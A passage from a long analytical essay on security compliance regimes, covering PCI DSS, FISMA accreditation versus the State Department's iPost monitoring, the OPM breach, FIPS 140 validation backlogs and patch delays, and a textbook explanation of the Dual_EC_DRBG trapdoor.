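Few critics think that merchants would be safer without PCI DSS. Dark Reading's *House subcommittee hearing highlights rift between retailers, credit card firms over PCI* (2009) reports that lawmakers at the same hearing warned that compliance was not enough but acknowledged that the standards were not "worthless". Mogull, who criticised the assessment system in 2007, also told Vaas that big retailers were encrypting data from their shop terminals for the first time. He thought PCI DSS was slowly forcing such improvements throughout the industry.

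The BuggyCart study offers some indirect support for this. Only three of the flaws that scanners could detect were gone from every certified version of the test site: default database passwords, web folders that anyone could browse, and a risky server setting called HTTP TRACE. The study found neither of the first two on any of the 1,203 real websites, and found the third on 4%. By contrast, only one scanning service required a fix for the unchecked scripts, which appeared on 63% of the real sites. We would expect this pattern if scans removed the flaws that scanning services required shops to fix. But the study had no comparison group of shops that didn't have to undergo scans, so it can't rule out that common shop software already had safe default settings for those flaws.

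Compliance does not seem to simply crowd out other security work. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues surveyed 40 US security professionals for *Above and Beyond* (2022) and found that 37 worked for organisations that had added measures they believed went beyond the rules. The most common was multi-factor authentication, such as asking for a code as well as a password, which 32 reported. Only 10 of the 40 thought that compliance alone protected their organisation against most threats.

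The survey is good evidence against the strongest version of crowding out, in which compliance leaves no money or time for anything else, but it can't show whether these organisations would have done more without the rules. Half of the participants said budget limits affected their decisions about extra measures, and 21 said a past security incident had prompted some of those measures, so the extra protection often came after the harm. The sample was also small and self-selected, and only 14 participants worked with PCI DSS. Some participants may have been wrong about which measures the rules already required.

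### The customised approach

Version 4.0 of PCI DSS gives firms an alternative to following the list. Under the "defined approach", a firm does what a requirement says and the assessor carries out the tests listed with it. Under the new "customised approach", the firm designs its own safeguard to meet the requirement's stated objective. For example, the objective of the 90-day password rule is to stop anyone using a stolen password indefinitely, which a firm may be able to do without making people change their passwords. The firm must document its safeguard, analyse the risk and provide evidence that the safeguard works. The assessor then devises tests for it.

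This could reduce means-ends decoupling, because a firm no longer has to use a measure it knows is ineffective. It could also make policy-practice decoupling harder to detect, since an assessor who writes the tests has more discretion than one who follows a script.

Most merchants can't use the customised approach, because it isn't available to firms that assess themselves by questionnaire. It also doesn't apply to every requirement; a firm can't use it, for instance, to justify keeping magnetic stripe data after a payment has gone through. The council intended it for organisations with mature risk management. There seem to be no public figures on how many organisations have used it or whether their security has improved.

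## Crowding out: paperwork and monitoring in US federal agencies

Critics of FISMA, the federal information security law, accused it of more than checkbox compliance. They argued that agencies spent so much on the required paperwork that they had too little left to protect their computers. To support a claim of crowding out, someone has to show three things:

1. A better method was available at the time.
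2. The required method used up money, staff or attention.
3. Without the requirement, the agency would have spent those resources on the better method.

The third effect, crowding out, is the hardest to show because it concerns something that didn't happen. Most security professionals in the survey said they went beyond rules such as PCI DSS, but that doesn't settle the question for private firms. The State Department provides better evidence because it ran the required method and a newer one at the same time and reported figures for both.

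### Certification and accreditation

The required method was certification and accreditation. Certification is a technical evaluation of a computer system's safeguards, and accreditation is a manager's formal decision to let the system operate. GAO's *Information Security* (2004), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process that NIST had just updated. In outline, an agency had to:

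1. Categorise the system as low, moderate or high impact, according to how much harm a breach could do.
2. Select security controls for that category from NIST's catalogue.
3. Document the controls in a security plan.
4. Assess whether the controls work. An agency could assess its own low-impact systems, but others needed an independent assessor.
5. Authorise the system. A senior manager from outside the security staff reviews the plan, the assessment and a list of unfixed weaknesses, then accepts the remaining risk in writing or refuses.

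An authorisation lasted up to three years, or until the system changed significantly. The three-year limit came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. FISMA didn't require agencies to do certification and accreditation, though it did require them to test their security at least once a year. OMB could therefore change the three-year cycle without asking Congress.

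OMB also made the share of accredited systems a key measure of each agency's performance. An agency needed 90% of its systems accredited to earn a green rating on the president's management scorecard, and OMB could deny funding to systems that lacked accreditation.

This gave agencies a strong incentive to report high numbers. The average across 24 agencies was 63% in the first half of fiscal year 2004, but they didn't all count the same thing. The Defense Department counted systems with only temporary permission to operate, while the National Science Foundation left them out. The housing department reported 72% in 2002 but zero in 2004 because its officials doubted the quality of their own process.

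GAO then checked the documents for 32 important systems at four agencies, which it had chosen mainly because they reported high rates on OMB's measure. Only 22 systems had results from tests of their controls. Nineteen had a plan for keeping the system running in an emergency, and the agencies had tested eight of those plans. For 15 of the 32, the documents didn't identify the remaining risk that the manager was supposed to be accepting. Only one of the four agencies, the Commerce Department, routinely checked the quality of the work. The sample was too small to give a rate for the whole government.

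### The State Department's alternative

In 2008 the State Department began scoring the security of its computers with a system called iPost. Automated tools scanned Windows computers at embassies and offices for problems such as missing software updates and unsafe settings. Each problem added points to the computer's score. iPost averaged the scores for each site and converted the average to a letter grade, which senior managers received every month.

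The formula gave extra weight to the worst flaws. State cubed each flaw's standard severity rating, which runs from 0 to 10, and divided the result by 100. A flaw rated 8 therefore scored 5.12 points, while two flaws rated 4 scored 1.28 points together, even though the ratings add up to 8 in both cases.

John Streufert, the State Department's chief information security officer, described the results to a House subcommittee in *Federal Information Security* (Streufert, 2010). He reported that measured risk on the main unclassified network fell by nearly 90% at overseas sites and 89% at domestic ones in the year to July 2009. He had good reason to target known flaws, because penetration tests had shown that 80% of successful attacks used them, as he told a conference covered by Route Fifty (2009), a news site for government managers.

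More frequent checking also suited a network that changed quickly. The State Department counted 150 to 200 significant software changes a week, or about 24,000 over a three-year accreditation cycle, so a report written at the start of the cycle would soon have been out of date.

GAO reviewed iPost in *Information Security* (GAO, 2011) and concluded that it had improved security, partly by motivating staff to fix the most serious flaws first. But GAO also found reasons not to treat the 89% figure as a fall in the department's overall risk. iPost scored only Windows computers, leaving out routers, switches and firewalls. State couldn't show how far the scores reflected the likelihood or consequences of an attack on its network. State also adjusted scores to make comparisons between sites fairer, so a score could fall without anyone fixing a problem.

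The scans also reached fewer computers than planned. GAO examined 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010. Only 7% of the scans reached every Windows computer at the site, and 28% reached less than 40% of them.

One part of the iPost score relied on regular password changes, a method that was already in doubt. iPost added a point for every day that a user's password was more than 60 days old, unless the account required a smart card. A password ten days overdue for a change counted as much as the most severe software flaw. State designed the score before the University of North Carolina study of how easily attackers could guess changed passwords came out in October 2010, so it can't be blamed for ignoring the study. But the example shows that measuring something every day does not make it a valid measure of risk.

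The evidence on actual attacks is harder to interpret. State recorded 2,104 incidents in 2008 and more than 3,000 in the first half of 2010 alone, even as its measured risk fell. Attackers may have become more active, or staff may have become better at noticing them. A count of successful intrusions before and after iPost would have been a better test, but the department did not publish one. In November 2014 it had to shut down parts of its unclassified email system after an intrusion. The breach shows that a low risk score didn't mean the network was safe, though one breach doesn't show that iPost failed.

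### What the paperwork displaced

Good evidence supports the first part of the crowding-out claim. For the areas it covered, iPost gave staff more recent and more useful information than a report updated every three years. The basic idea was also available early. State told GAO that the US Agency for International Development had used a similar approach in 2003 and cut its measured risk by two-thirds in six months. In 2006 Bruce Brody, a former security official at two federal departments, argued that continuous scanning could replace much of the accreditation paperwork, according to Nextgov's *Security experts fault FISMA paperwork*.

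Streufert said that State had produced 95,000 pages of reports over six years at a cost of $130 million, or roughly $1,400 a page. Senator Tom Carper put the cost at $38 million for three years of reports. Streufert's figure works out to about $22 million a year and Carper's to about $13 million, but they may have counted different years or different costs. For comparison, State's entire information technology budget was about $1.2 billion in 2010.

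Staff time may have mattered more than money. State's first round of accreditation, from May 2003 to September 2004, occupied a team of 155, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2005). Many of them were on loan from the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, which also monitored the department's networks and responded to intrusions. This is the closest to direct evidence of crowding out, although it isn't clear how many of the 155 would otherwise have been monitoring networks or responding to intrusions. Commerce Department officials told GAO that they had moved money from other internal uses to pay for accreditation, but GAO didn't report which ones.

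Alan Paller made the strongest version of the claim at the same 2010 hearing as Streufert. He argued that FISMA had forced agencies to spend more on compliance than on "actual security" and had wasted billions of dollars (Paller 2010, *Federal Information Security*). Paller was research director of SANS, a security training organisation that stood to gain if agencies spent more on technical work and less on reports. His testimony was also advocacy, since he was urging Congress to pass a bill to change FISMA.

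Paller didn't support this with a breakdown of any agency's security budget. His most specific evidence of displacement was a remark by an unnamed head of security at a power company, who said he had been made to hire a writer instead of a security specialist. Paller blamed FISMA for spreading a "culture of compliance" to the electricity industry. The hiring decision is the kind of evidence needed to show crowding out, but it is one second-hand case from outside the federal government.

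The State Department's experience counts against the strongest version of the crowding-out argument. The department built iPost while it was still subject to FISMA, and Streufert told Congress that the new scores supplemented its FISMA reports. He also said that continuously updated data had cut the cost of certification and accreditation by 62%. At the 2009 conference he said, "Maybe we don't need to change FISMA," and suggested that agencies treat annual checks as a minimum. An opinion article, Route Fifty's *FISMA*, argued that the law had helped, because State probably couldn't have monitored its systems without the inventory that FISMA required.

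The paperwork could still have delayed iPost, which State started more than five years after FISMA became law. But officials told GAO that some of the difficulty arose because no commercial product could do what they needed when they began. The paperwork probably took some people and money away from better security work. The evidence doesn't show how much, or that agencies would have adopted continuous monitoring much sooner without the paperwork.

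### The Office of Personnel Management breach

In the summer of 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civil service, disclosed that intruders had stolen the personnel records of about 4.2 million current and former federal employees and, in a related theft, records from background checks on 21.5 million people. Critics of FISMA could point out that OPM had been filing required security reports for more than a decade. In early 2004, 94% of the agency's systems were accredited, which looked excellent on OMB's measure.

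But by the time of the thefts, OPM wasn't following the required method. Its inspector general reported in November 2014 that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without a valid authorisation. The agency didn't have a complete inventory of its servers and databases. None of its 47 major applications required users to log in with a smart card, although OMB had told agencies to adopt the cards. The inspector general recommended that OPM consider shutting down the unauthorised systems. OPM kept them running, and in April 2015 its chief information officer extended the expired authorisations.

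The lack of smart cards probably mattered most, because the intruders got in with a contractor's stolen login details. A Republican staff report for the House oversight committee concluded in 2016 that basic required controls could have prevented or greatly limited the theft. The breach was therefore mainly a case of policy-practice decoupling, a failure to follow the rule. It is also a poor example of crowding out, because OPM had neglected both the paperwork and the protection.

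But the method itself had weaknesses. An up-to-date authorisation wouldn't have stopped someone with a stolen password unless the manager had required smart cards before signing. A review every three years also can't detect an intruder who is already inside. OPM found the intrusion in April 2015 with the help of newer monitoring tools. The annual FISMA audit identified serious weaknesses before any theft of background checks became public, but the auditors couldn't force the agency to fix them.

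### Was the law at fault?

Gregory Wilshusen, GAO's director of information security issues, had already told a House subcommittee that an underlying cause of federal agencies' weaknesses was that they had "not yet fully or effectively implemented" the security programmes that FISMA required. In 2009, 21 of the 24 major agencies reported significant weaknesses.

NIST also defended the law in *Top 10 Myths*, a 2014 presentation to federal security managers. The first myth was that FISMA focused more on compliance than on effective security, and the fourth was "FISMA is just a paperwork exercise." The slides gave no evidence against either claim, and NIST had written much of the guidance that critics were complaining about.

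But officials who defended the law's aims also criticised the way OMB measured progress. Wilshusen said in Route Fifty's *Compliance reporting bogs down cybersecurity, officials say* (2009) that agencies had told GAO they mostly collected measures of compliance because OMB's reporting rules required them. OMB largely accepted the criticism. Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer at OMB, told the Senate in *More Security, Less Waste* that "a focus on compliance rather than outcomes" had held back federal security (Kundra, 2009).

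These views can be reconciled. FISMA required agencies to assess risks, test controls and fix weaknesses, but OMB rewarded them for the number of systems they had accredited. An agency could therefore improve its rating by producing documents while leaving much of the law's substance undone. On this reading, agencies hadn't implemented the law, as GAO found, and were producing documents instead, as the critics said.

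### The move to continuous monitoring

NIST's 2004 guidance included a continuous monitoring phase. A NIST official told GAO at the time that the older approach of testing a system at a single point in time had been adequate 20 years earlier but no longer was. OMB nevertheless kept the three-year cycle until September 2011, when it told agencies that continuous monitoring could replace a separate reauthorisation.

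That was more than seven years after NIST's guidance. The three-year cycle is a borderline case of a frozen method. It qualifies if the official's statement counts as evidence that the cycle no longer worked, but the statement was an expert's opinion, not a measurement. State published its results in 2009, and the delay from then was about two years, which is normal for revising a rule.

Agencies' practices didn't change immediately when the rule did. Around the same time, GAO found that two of 24 agencies had no continuous monitoring programme and 15 others had weaknesses in theirs, according to Dark Reading's *New federal government guidelines mandate monthly reporting*.

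Congress revised FISMA in December 2014. The new law gave the Department of Homeland Security power to issue binding security directives to civilian agencies and required OMB to remove wasteful reporting from its main information policy. OMB issued the revised policy in July 2016, formally allowing ongoing authorisation based on continuous monitoring, but agencies still had to undergo annual independent evaluations.

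The State Department's later record suggests that better monitoring was not enough. In 2023 GAO found that the department was still using 23,689 pieces of end-of-life hardware, along with some operating system software that had reached end of life more than 13 years earlier. In 2026 budget testimony, the department's Office of Inspector General reported that its annual audit had again found that the department had not fully implemented an information security programme.

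### The 2025 and 2026 reforms

Three recent reforms are based on similar complaints about paperwork. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its version of NIST's Risk Management Framework, the successor to certification and accreditation. It criticized the old process for relying on static checklists and manual work. The new process has five phases, from designing a system to operating it, and relies more on automation and continuous monitoring.

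In January 2026 OMB withdrew a 2022 requirement that agencies obtain signed statements from software suppliers that they had followed NIST's secure development practices. Agencies may still ask for the statements. OMB argued that the requirement had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. This is another claim of crowding out, and it needs the same evidence about what suppliers and agencies would otherwise have done.

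The third reform concerns FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Its new process, FedRAMP 20x, began in March 2025 and replaces much of the written description of a service's security with indicators that software can check automatically. The programme piloted the process on low-impact services, then on moderate-impact ones, and planned to open it more widely in 2026.

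There seems to be no public evidence yet that any of the three reduces breaches. FedRAMP can show whether it approves services faster, but faster approval doesn't show that the services are more secure. A more useful test would be to have independent attackers try to break into services approved under the old and new processes.

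## Validation delay: testing cryptographic modules under FIPS 140

Slow approval can do harm even when the required test is good. In the FIPS 140 programme, laboratories have caught many flaws in cryptographic modules before the products went on sale. But officials have at times taken about two years to review modules that laboratories had already tested, and a module can lose its validated status when its maker fixes a bug.

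### From the laboratory to a certificate

A vendor first chooses one of four security levels. Level 1 is common for software, and the higher levels add protection against physical tampering. According to NIST's *Modules In Process* and the slides of a testing laboratory, the module then goes through these steps:

1. The vendor and laboratory run test inputs through each encryption algorithm, and NIST checks the outputs against the correct answers. A separate test covers the source of the random data from which the module makes keys.
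2. An accredited laboratory tests the whole module against the standard and reviews its source code and documents.
3. The laboratory sends its report to the government with a signed letter recommending validation, and NIST collects a fee.
4. Officials make a quick first check and return the report if they find problems. The module then waits until reviewers are free.
5. Reviewers read the report and write comments.
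6. The laboratory answers the comments, which may mean more testing or new documents, and officials check the answers.
7. After a final check, officials assign a certificate number and publish it.

A full certificate lasts five years. In his slides *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, Jason Lawlor (2025) of Lightship Security, one of 23 accredited laboratories, estimated that testing a Level 1 module takes two to four months. He also estimated that the government programme had about 15 staff.

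An agency can't start using a module while it waits for validation, because NIST counts unvalidated cryptography as no protection. Much unvalidated cryptography is excellent, but bad encryption is hard to recognise. Its output looks as random as that of good encryption, and a product with guessable keys will appear to work normally. If agencies could give partial credit to unvalidated modules, each would again need its own experts to decide how much. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, an agency must also stop using a module if officials revoke its validation.

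The official fees are modest for a large company. The laboratory atsec (2020) listed NIST's charge for a new Level 1 module as $8,000, up from $6,000 in fiscal years 2017 and 2018. NIST charges another $5,500 for a full review of a module's source of randomness, and it can bill extra for complex or poorly prepared reports. The vendor also pays the laboratory and often a consultant, and it assigns its own engineers to the work. Lawlor warned vendors that laboratory fees "can be significant" but gave no figure, and there seem to be no reliable public estimates of the full cost. A long wait may cost a vendor more than any of these fees if it loses federal sales in the meantime.

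### The queue

The programme has had a backlog for years. NIST was already warning of a "significant backlog" in September 2020, the month it began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard. NIST still had the same warning on its website in February 2023.

Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through validation, reported in *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* that only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3 by early 2024. It also reported that the government's part of a FIPS 140-3 validation took 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days by May 2024. Modules under the older version, FIPS 140-2, took a little over a year.

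In February 2024 officials offered a shortcut, at first called provisional validation and later interim validation, to vendors that had submitted modules before 1 January 2024. Officials would rely more on the laboratory's work, a policy they described as "trust but verify", and issue a certificate lasting two years instead of five. A vendor could extend the certificate to five years by submitting an updated report. Corsec cautioned that agencies might not accept interim certificates when buying products.

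NIST and the laboratories disagree about how well this worked. On its programme page, NIST says the interim option "greatly ramped up" processing. Lawlor thought it hadn't significantly shortened the process, and his slides still showed 13 to 15 months in the queue in October 2025. That is well below the 728 days Corsec reported for May 2024, although the two figures may not measure exactly the same period. The interim certificates probably helped the vendors that had waited longest, but those that submitted later still faced waits of more than a year.

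Lawlor also reported the programme's new promise to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by the middle of 2026, partly by doing narrower reviews of some modules, such as Level 1 software.

The official list of modules in process shows some of what happened next. The September 2025 figure comes from Lawlor's slides. The two figures from the summer of 2026 come from *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) and a second snapshot, both by sec-certs, an open-source project at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic that saves copies of the list. NIST published the last figure itself.

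| Date | Modules in process |
|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 236 |
| 24 July 2026 | 244 |
| 10 August 2026 | 217 |
| 30 November 2026 | 181 |

Although the list was longer in July 2026 than when officials made their promise, they may have come close to keeping it. By 10 August only about 20 of the modules listed by name were waiting for a review to begin. By 30 November there were 13, nine of which had started waiting within the previous five weeks. The other four, all storage drives from the chip maker SK hynix, had waited longer, one of them since August 2025, and the list doesn't explain why.

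One module's history shows where the time used to go. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for Intel's FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module gives these dates:

| Stage | Began | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review | 7 June 2025 | 250 |
| Review | 12 February 2026 | 50 |
| Laboratory answering comments | 3 April 2026 | 40 |
| Officials checking the answers | 13 May 2026 | 1 |
| Final check | 14 May 2026 | not recorded |

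After its time in the laboratory, the module spent 341 days on the list before its final check. For almost three-quarters of those days, it was waiting for a reviewer.

### Estimating the wait with Little's law

Vendors want to know how long a new submission will take. Little's law, a formula from the mathematics of queues, gives a simple estimate:

average wait = number waiting ÷ number completed per month

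Lawlor's slides show 236 modules in process in September 2025 and seven validations in August and September combined, or 3.5 a month. At that rate, the estimated wait is about 67 months (236 ÷ 3.5), so a module submitted that autumn would wait until 2031.

That estimate is far too long. The Intel module was already on the list in September 2025 and reached its final check eight months later, and Lawlor estimated 13 to 15 months. Little's law describes long-run averages in a fairly stable queue, and two slow months are a poor guide to the long run. The law also covers every departure from the queue, including modules that vendors withdraw, but the slides included only certificates.

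Later certificate numbers allow a rough check of the estimated wait. The storage company UD info (2026) announced that it had received certificate 5479 on 12 August 2026. NIST lists certificate 5581, for a cryptographic module used with the Go programming language, as expiring on 12 November 2031, so officials must have issued it around 13 November 2026. If they number certificates in order, they issued about 102 in three months, or 33 a month. With an average of about 200 modules in process, the estimated wait falls to six months. The real wait may be slightly longer, because some certificates are for rebranded copies of validated modules, which need less review.

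One vendor's experience fits the lower estimate reasonably well. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, reported that the software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 and expected a certificate by the end of the year. On 30 November, more than six months later, officials were checking the laboratory's answers to their comments.

How long vendors wait depends on how fast officials issue certificates as well as on the length of the list. The 181 modules listed on 30 November would take five or six months to clear at 33 certificates a month, but more than four years at 3.5. Officials are responsible for only part of the delay. Of the 172 modules that the November list named, 65 were back with their laboratories for corrections or answers to comments, including one that had been there for a year.

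### Has automation helped?

NIST has automated much of the algorithm testing, in which a computer compares a module's outputs with the right answers. Reviewing a laboratory's report is harder to automate because much of the evidence is in written documents.

One approach is to make laboratories submit this evidence in a standard format that software can process. NIST said in 2024 that reports in its new format would take significantly less time to review. But Corsec noted early that year that the format had bugs and hadn't yet led to any certificates. In April 2026 NIST was still predicting on its programme page that automated processing "will reduce the backlog".

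A more ambitious project, the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Project, aims to let vendors and laboratories submit test evidence to software that checks it against the rules. Vendors could eventually run the tests every time they change their code. In October 2025, Lawlor described the project as a pilot. There seem to be no public figures on how much time it has saved.

Waits fell in 2026, but officials were also doing narrower reviews, which may explain most of the improvement. To test whether the faster process lets more flaws through, NIST could give some modules both a full and a narrow review and compare the results.

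### Patched or certified

A certificate covers only the exact version that the laboratory tested. If the vendor changes one line of code to fix a security flaw, the new version isn't validated until officials approve the change. Until then, a federal agency has to choose between the certified version, which has a known flaw, and the corrected version, which legally counts as no encryption.

The rule itself discourages the agency from installing the patch, even though that is the safer choice. This isn't quite crowding out, because the agency may have plenty of money and staff to install it. The agency can face this choice even if FIPS 140 is up to date as a standard, because each certificate covers only one version of a product.

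OpenSSL, free encryption software that many websites and products use, shows how the problem arises. Its developers put the code that needs validation into a separate module called the FIPS provider. The provider first appeared on the official list in September 2021 and reached its final check in August 2022, according to sec-certs. The resulting certificate, number 4282, covered version 3.0.0. By the time a user signing as Tom.III wrote to the project's mailing list, OpenSSL had reached version 3.0.7. The later releases had fixed security flaws, and he couldn't tell whether any of them affected the provider. He asked whether he could use the old provider with the newer version of everything else.

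Because OpenSSL keeps its validated code in a separate provider, an operator can often install a patch without touching that code. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists publicly reported flaws and marks the ones that affect the provider. Most don't, as OpenSSL notes, but a few do. For those, the operator has to wait for a newly validated version, find another safeguard or run uncertified code. OpenSSL eventually had versions 3.0.8 and 3.0.9 added to the certificate. It also promises to disclose flaws in validated versions whether or not it has released a fix, so users at least know the risk.

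The OpenSSL project seems to have learned to update a module during its review. In August 2026, OpenSSL described version 3.5.4 on its website as under official review. The certificate that followed in November covers version 3.5.9.

NIST has cheaper procedures for smaller changes. The fees below are the base charges atsec listed in 2020 and exclude the laboratory's fee.

| Change | NIST's base fee |
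|---|---|
| New Level 1 module, or a change too large for the other routes | $8,000 |
| Moderate change to a validated module | $4,000 |
| Another company selling a validated module under its own name | $2,000 |
| Fix for a publicly listed security flaw, minor update or new physical casing | None |

The free route for security fixes removes one reason to delay a patch. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) also has a separate procedure for smaller submissions, so they don't have to wait behind new modules. A laboratory still has to check the change, and officials have to approve it. An operator with a known flaw most needs to know how long this usually takes, but there seem to be no published figures.

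Even after officials approve a fix, it may not reach the people who need it. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, explains that manufacturers sometimes build a copy of OpenSSL into their own programs. Updating OpenSSL on the computer does not update that copy, so the customer has to wait for the manufacturer. The certificate also lists the operating systems on which the laboratory tested the module. NIST lets vendors and users vouch for some others, but these remain outside the tested configuration.

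### Delay in adopting new algorithms

Validation can also hold back improvements that the government wants. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that most software now uses to agree on encryption keys and sign data. Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have such a computer, so data that must stay secret for decades may already be at risk. NIST has approved replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

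OpenSSL released both algorithms in April 2025 but didn't receive a certificate for a provider containing them until November 2026, about 19 months later. That time included preparation and laboratory testing as well as official review, so the queue accounts for only part of the delay. Meanwhile, browsers and other software outside regulated systems were already using post-quantum methods. AI companies replace their leading models several times in 19 months.

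Hurst searched a collection of 854 FIPS 140-3 certificates in December 2026 and found only 23 that covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Seventeen were for software and six for hardware security modules, devices that store keys and perform encryption. Of the eight software certificates that covered ML-DSA, officials had issued six in November. The number of certificates covering either algorithm seems to be rising quickly.

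Some vendors would have been slow even without the programme, because they have to add the new algorithms to their products and the devices on both ends of a connection have to support them. The comparison with browsers is suggestive, but it can't show how much sooner federal agencies would have switched if they could have used unvalidated modules.

### The end of FIPS 140-2

FIPS 140-2 dates from 2001. NIST stopped accepting entirely new modules under it in 2022 but let agencies keep buying validated ones until 21 September 2026, a date it had announced by September 2020. After that date, the remaining certificates moved to a historical list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*).

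After the change, agencies may keep using modules on the historical list in existing systems, but they shouldn't include them in new purchases. Two of OpenSSL's certificates, including number 4282, expired on the same day. A buyer who needed a currently validated OpenSSL module could use version 3.1.2, which has a FIPS 140-3 certificate until March 2030.

A certificate's status matters to some companies even if the software keeps running. Before the deadline, Allison warned in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that defence contractors relying on historical certificates could have trouble in audits. Allison works for CIQ, which sells its own validated Linux software and stood to gain if customers moved quickly. There seem to be no public data yet on whether the change delayed purchases, caused audit failures or led agencies to replace older systems.

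NIST handled its deadline better than the payment card council, which postponed its ban on SSL by two years. NIST gave six years' notice and kept to its date despite the backlog. This prevented FIPS 140-2 from remaining in force indefinitely, although old modules may stay in existing systems for many more years. The fixed date also strained the validation queue, because every vendor that wanted to keep selling to the government needed a new certificate by the same day.

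### What laboratory testing catches

The best evidence for the programme comes from its early years. NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in almost half of the modules they tested and in about a quarter of the algorithm implementations. Vendors had to correct these flaws before getting a certificate. Without testing, many of the flawed products would presumably have gone on sale, and few buyers would have had the skills to notice the flaws.

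These figures don't show how serious the flaws were or how many an attacker could have used. They are also more than 20 years old. Vendors now know what laboratories look for, and many build on modules that have already passed. If laboratories find fewer flaws today, vendors may have improved or the tests may catch less. Sending laboratories modules with deliberately planted flaws would be a useful experiment. Researchers used BuggyCart to test payment card scanning companies this way, but nobody seems to have published a similar experiment for cryptographic modules.

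### What the tests missed

A module can pass every required test and still have a serious weakness. In 2017 the cryptographers Shaanan Cohney, Matthew Green and Nadia Heninger published an attack called DUHK, short for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys". It exploited the ANSI X9.31 random number generator, which combines a secret key, the current time and a stored value to produce each number. An attacker who knows the key and sees some of the output can guess the time, work out the stored value and predict later output, which may include the keys that protect private traffic.

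The key therefore has to be secret, but some vendors wrote the same one into every copy of their product. The researchers read the public certification documents for hundreds of products and found 12 that described a fixed key. They then showed they could decrypt traffic from older versions of Fortinet's FortiGate network devices.

The usual algorithm test couldn't have caught this, because it checks whether the generator gives the right output for a particular key, and a generator with a fixed key can do that. A human reviewer could have noticed the problem, since the vendors had described it in documents that laboratories and officials were supposed to read. Other cryptographers had explained in 1998 what an attacker could do with a known key, but the generator stayed on NIST's approved list until January 2016. By the standard used for password expiry, there is a strong case for calling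 the generator's approval frozen, although the generator was safe if vendors kept the key secret, and no rule required them to choose it.

EUCLEAK shows that more demanding evaluations can also miss a flaw for years. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab found that the time some Infineon security chips took to create a digital signature varied slightly depending on secret data. By measuring the electromagnetic signals from a YubiKey 5, a device people use to log in to accounts, he could recover its secret key and copy the device. The attack needed physical access to the device, expensive equipment and considerable skill. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria.

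Common Criteria is a separate scheme, so EUCLEAK is only indirect evidence about FIPS 140 testing. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), from the security blog 808bits, reports that modules with FIPS validation had the flaw too. It also describes an earlier YubiKey whose FIPS version was less secure than the consumer model. The self-tests that the standard required caused this weakness by leaving predictable data behind, which the device then used in place of some of its random numbers.

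Many other flaws come to light only after certification. Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University discussed her team's 2024 analysis in Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026). Excluding smartcards, about 60% of the flaws that the team matched to certified products became public after the certification date. Most of the team's data came from Common Criteria. Buyers need to check for these later flaws, because a certificate can't list them. The laboratories did not necessarily do poor work, since some kinds of attack may have been unknown when they tested the products.

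As the IBM 4758 showed, a FIPS 140 certificate doesn't cover the software around the module. Even within the module, laboratories check whether the vendor has implemented an approved algorithm correctly, not whether NIST should have approved it, so a module could use the suspect random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG and still pass.

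## A compromised method in a mandated standard: Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, in June 2006 and withdrew its approval in June 2015. For most of that time, cryptographers knew that its designers could have built in a secret way to predict its output. The designers worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and intercepts other people's.

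### What a random number generator does

A key protects data only if nobody can guess it, so encryption software needs unpredictable numbers. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) explains that physical sources of randomness are too slow for the number of keys modern communication uses. Software therefore takes a short random number from a physical source and uses a formula to stretch it into a long sequence.

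The generator keeps a secret number called its state, which it updates after each output. Anyone who learns the state can run the same formula and predict every later output. Eavesdroppers usually see some of the output, because computers also use the generator for nonces, random values that they send unencrypted when they open a connection. A good generator makes it practically impossible to work back from a nonce to the state.

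Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, does its calculations with points on an elliptic curve. Each point is a pair of 256-bit numbers (x, y) that satisfies the curve's equation. There is a rule for adding two points to get a third, and sP means the point P added to itself s times. A computer can quickly calculate sP from s and P, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP. Much of today's encryption depends on this difficulty.

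NIST's standard supplied two fixed points, P and Q. From a state s, the generator takes two steps:

1. It calculates sQ, drops the first 16 bits of the x-coordinate and outputs the other 240 bits, or 30 bytes.
2. It calculates sP and uses the x-coordinate as the next state.

### The trapdoor

Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Multiplying the output point sQ by d then gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the point whose x-coordinate is the generator's next state.

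The only obstacle is the 16 missing bits. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, describe how to get past it:

1. Take 30 bytes of output and try all 2^16 (65,536) possibilities for the missing bits.
2. Discard those that aren't the x-coordinate of any point on the curve, which leaves about half.
3. Multiply each remaining point by d. The x-coordinate of the result is a candidate for the next state.
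4. Use each candidate to calculate the next output, and keep those that match the next bytes the generator really produced.

Two more bytes are usually enough for the last step. A wrong candidate has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching them, so about 33,000 candidates produce an average of 0.5 false matches.

A toy example shows why the multiplication works. On a curve with only 11 points, multiples of P repeat like the hours on an 11-hour clock, so 12P = P. If Q = 4P, then d = 3, because 3Q = 12P = P. If the secret state is 5, the output point is 5Q = 20P = 9P. An attacker who multiplies this point by 3 gets 27P, which equals 5P, without learning that the state was 5.

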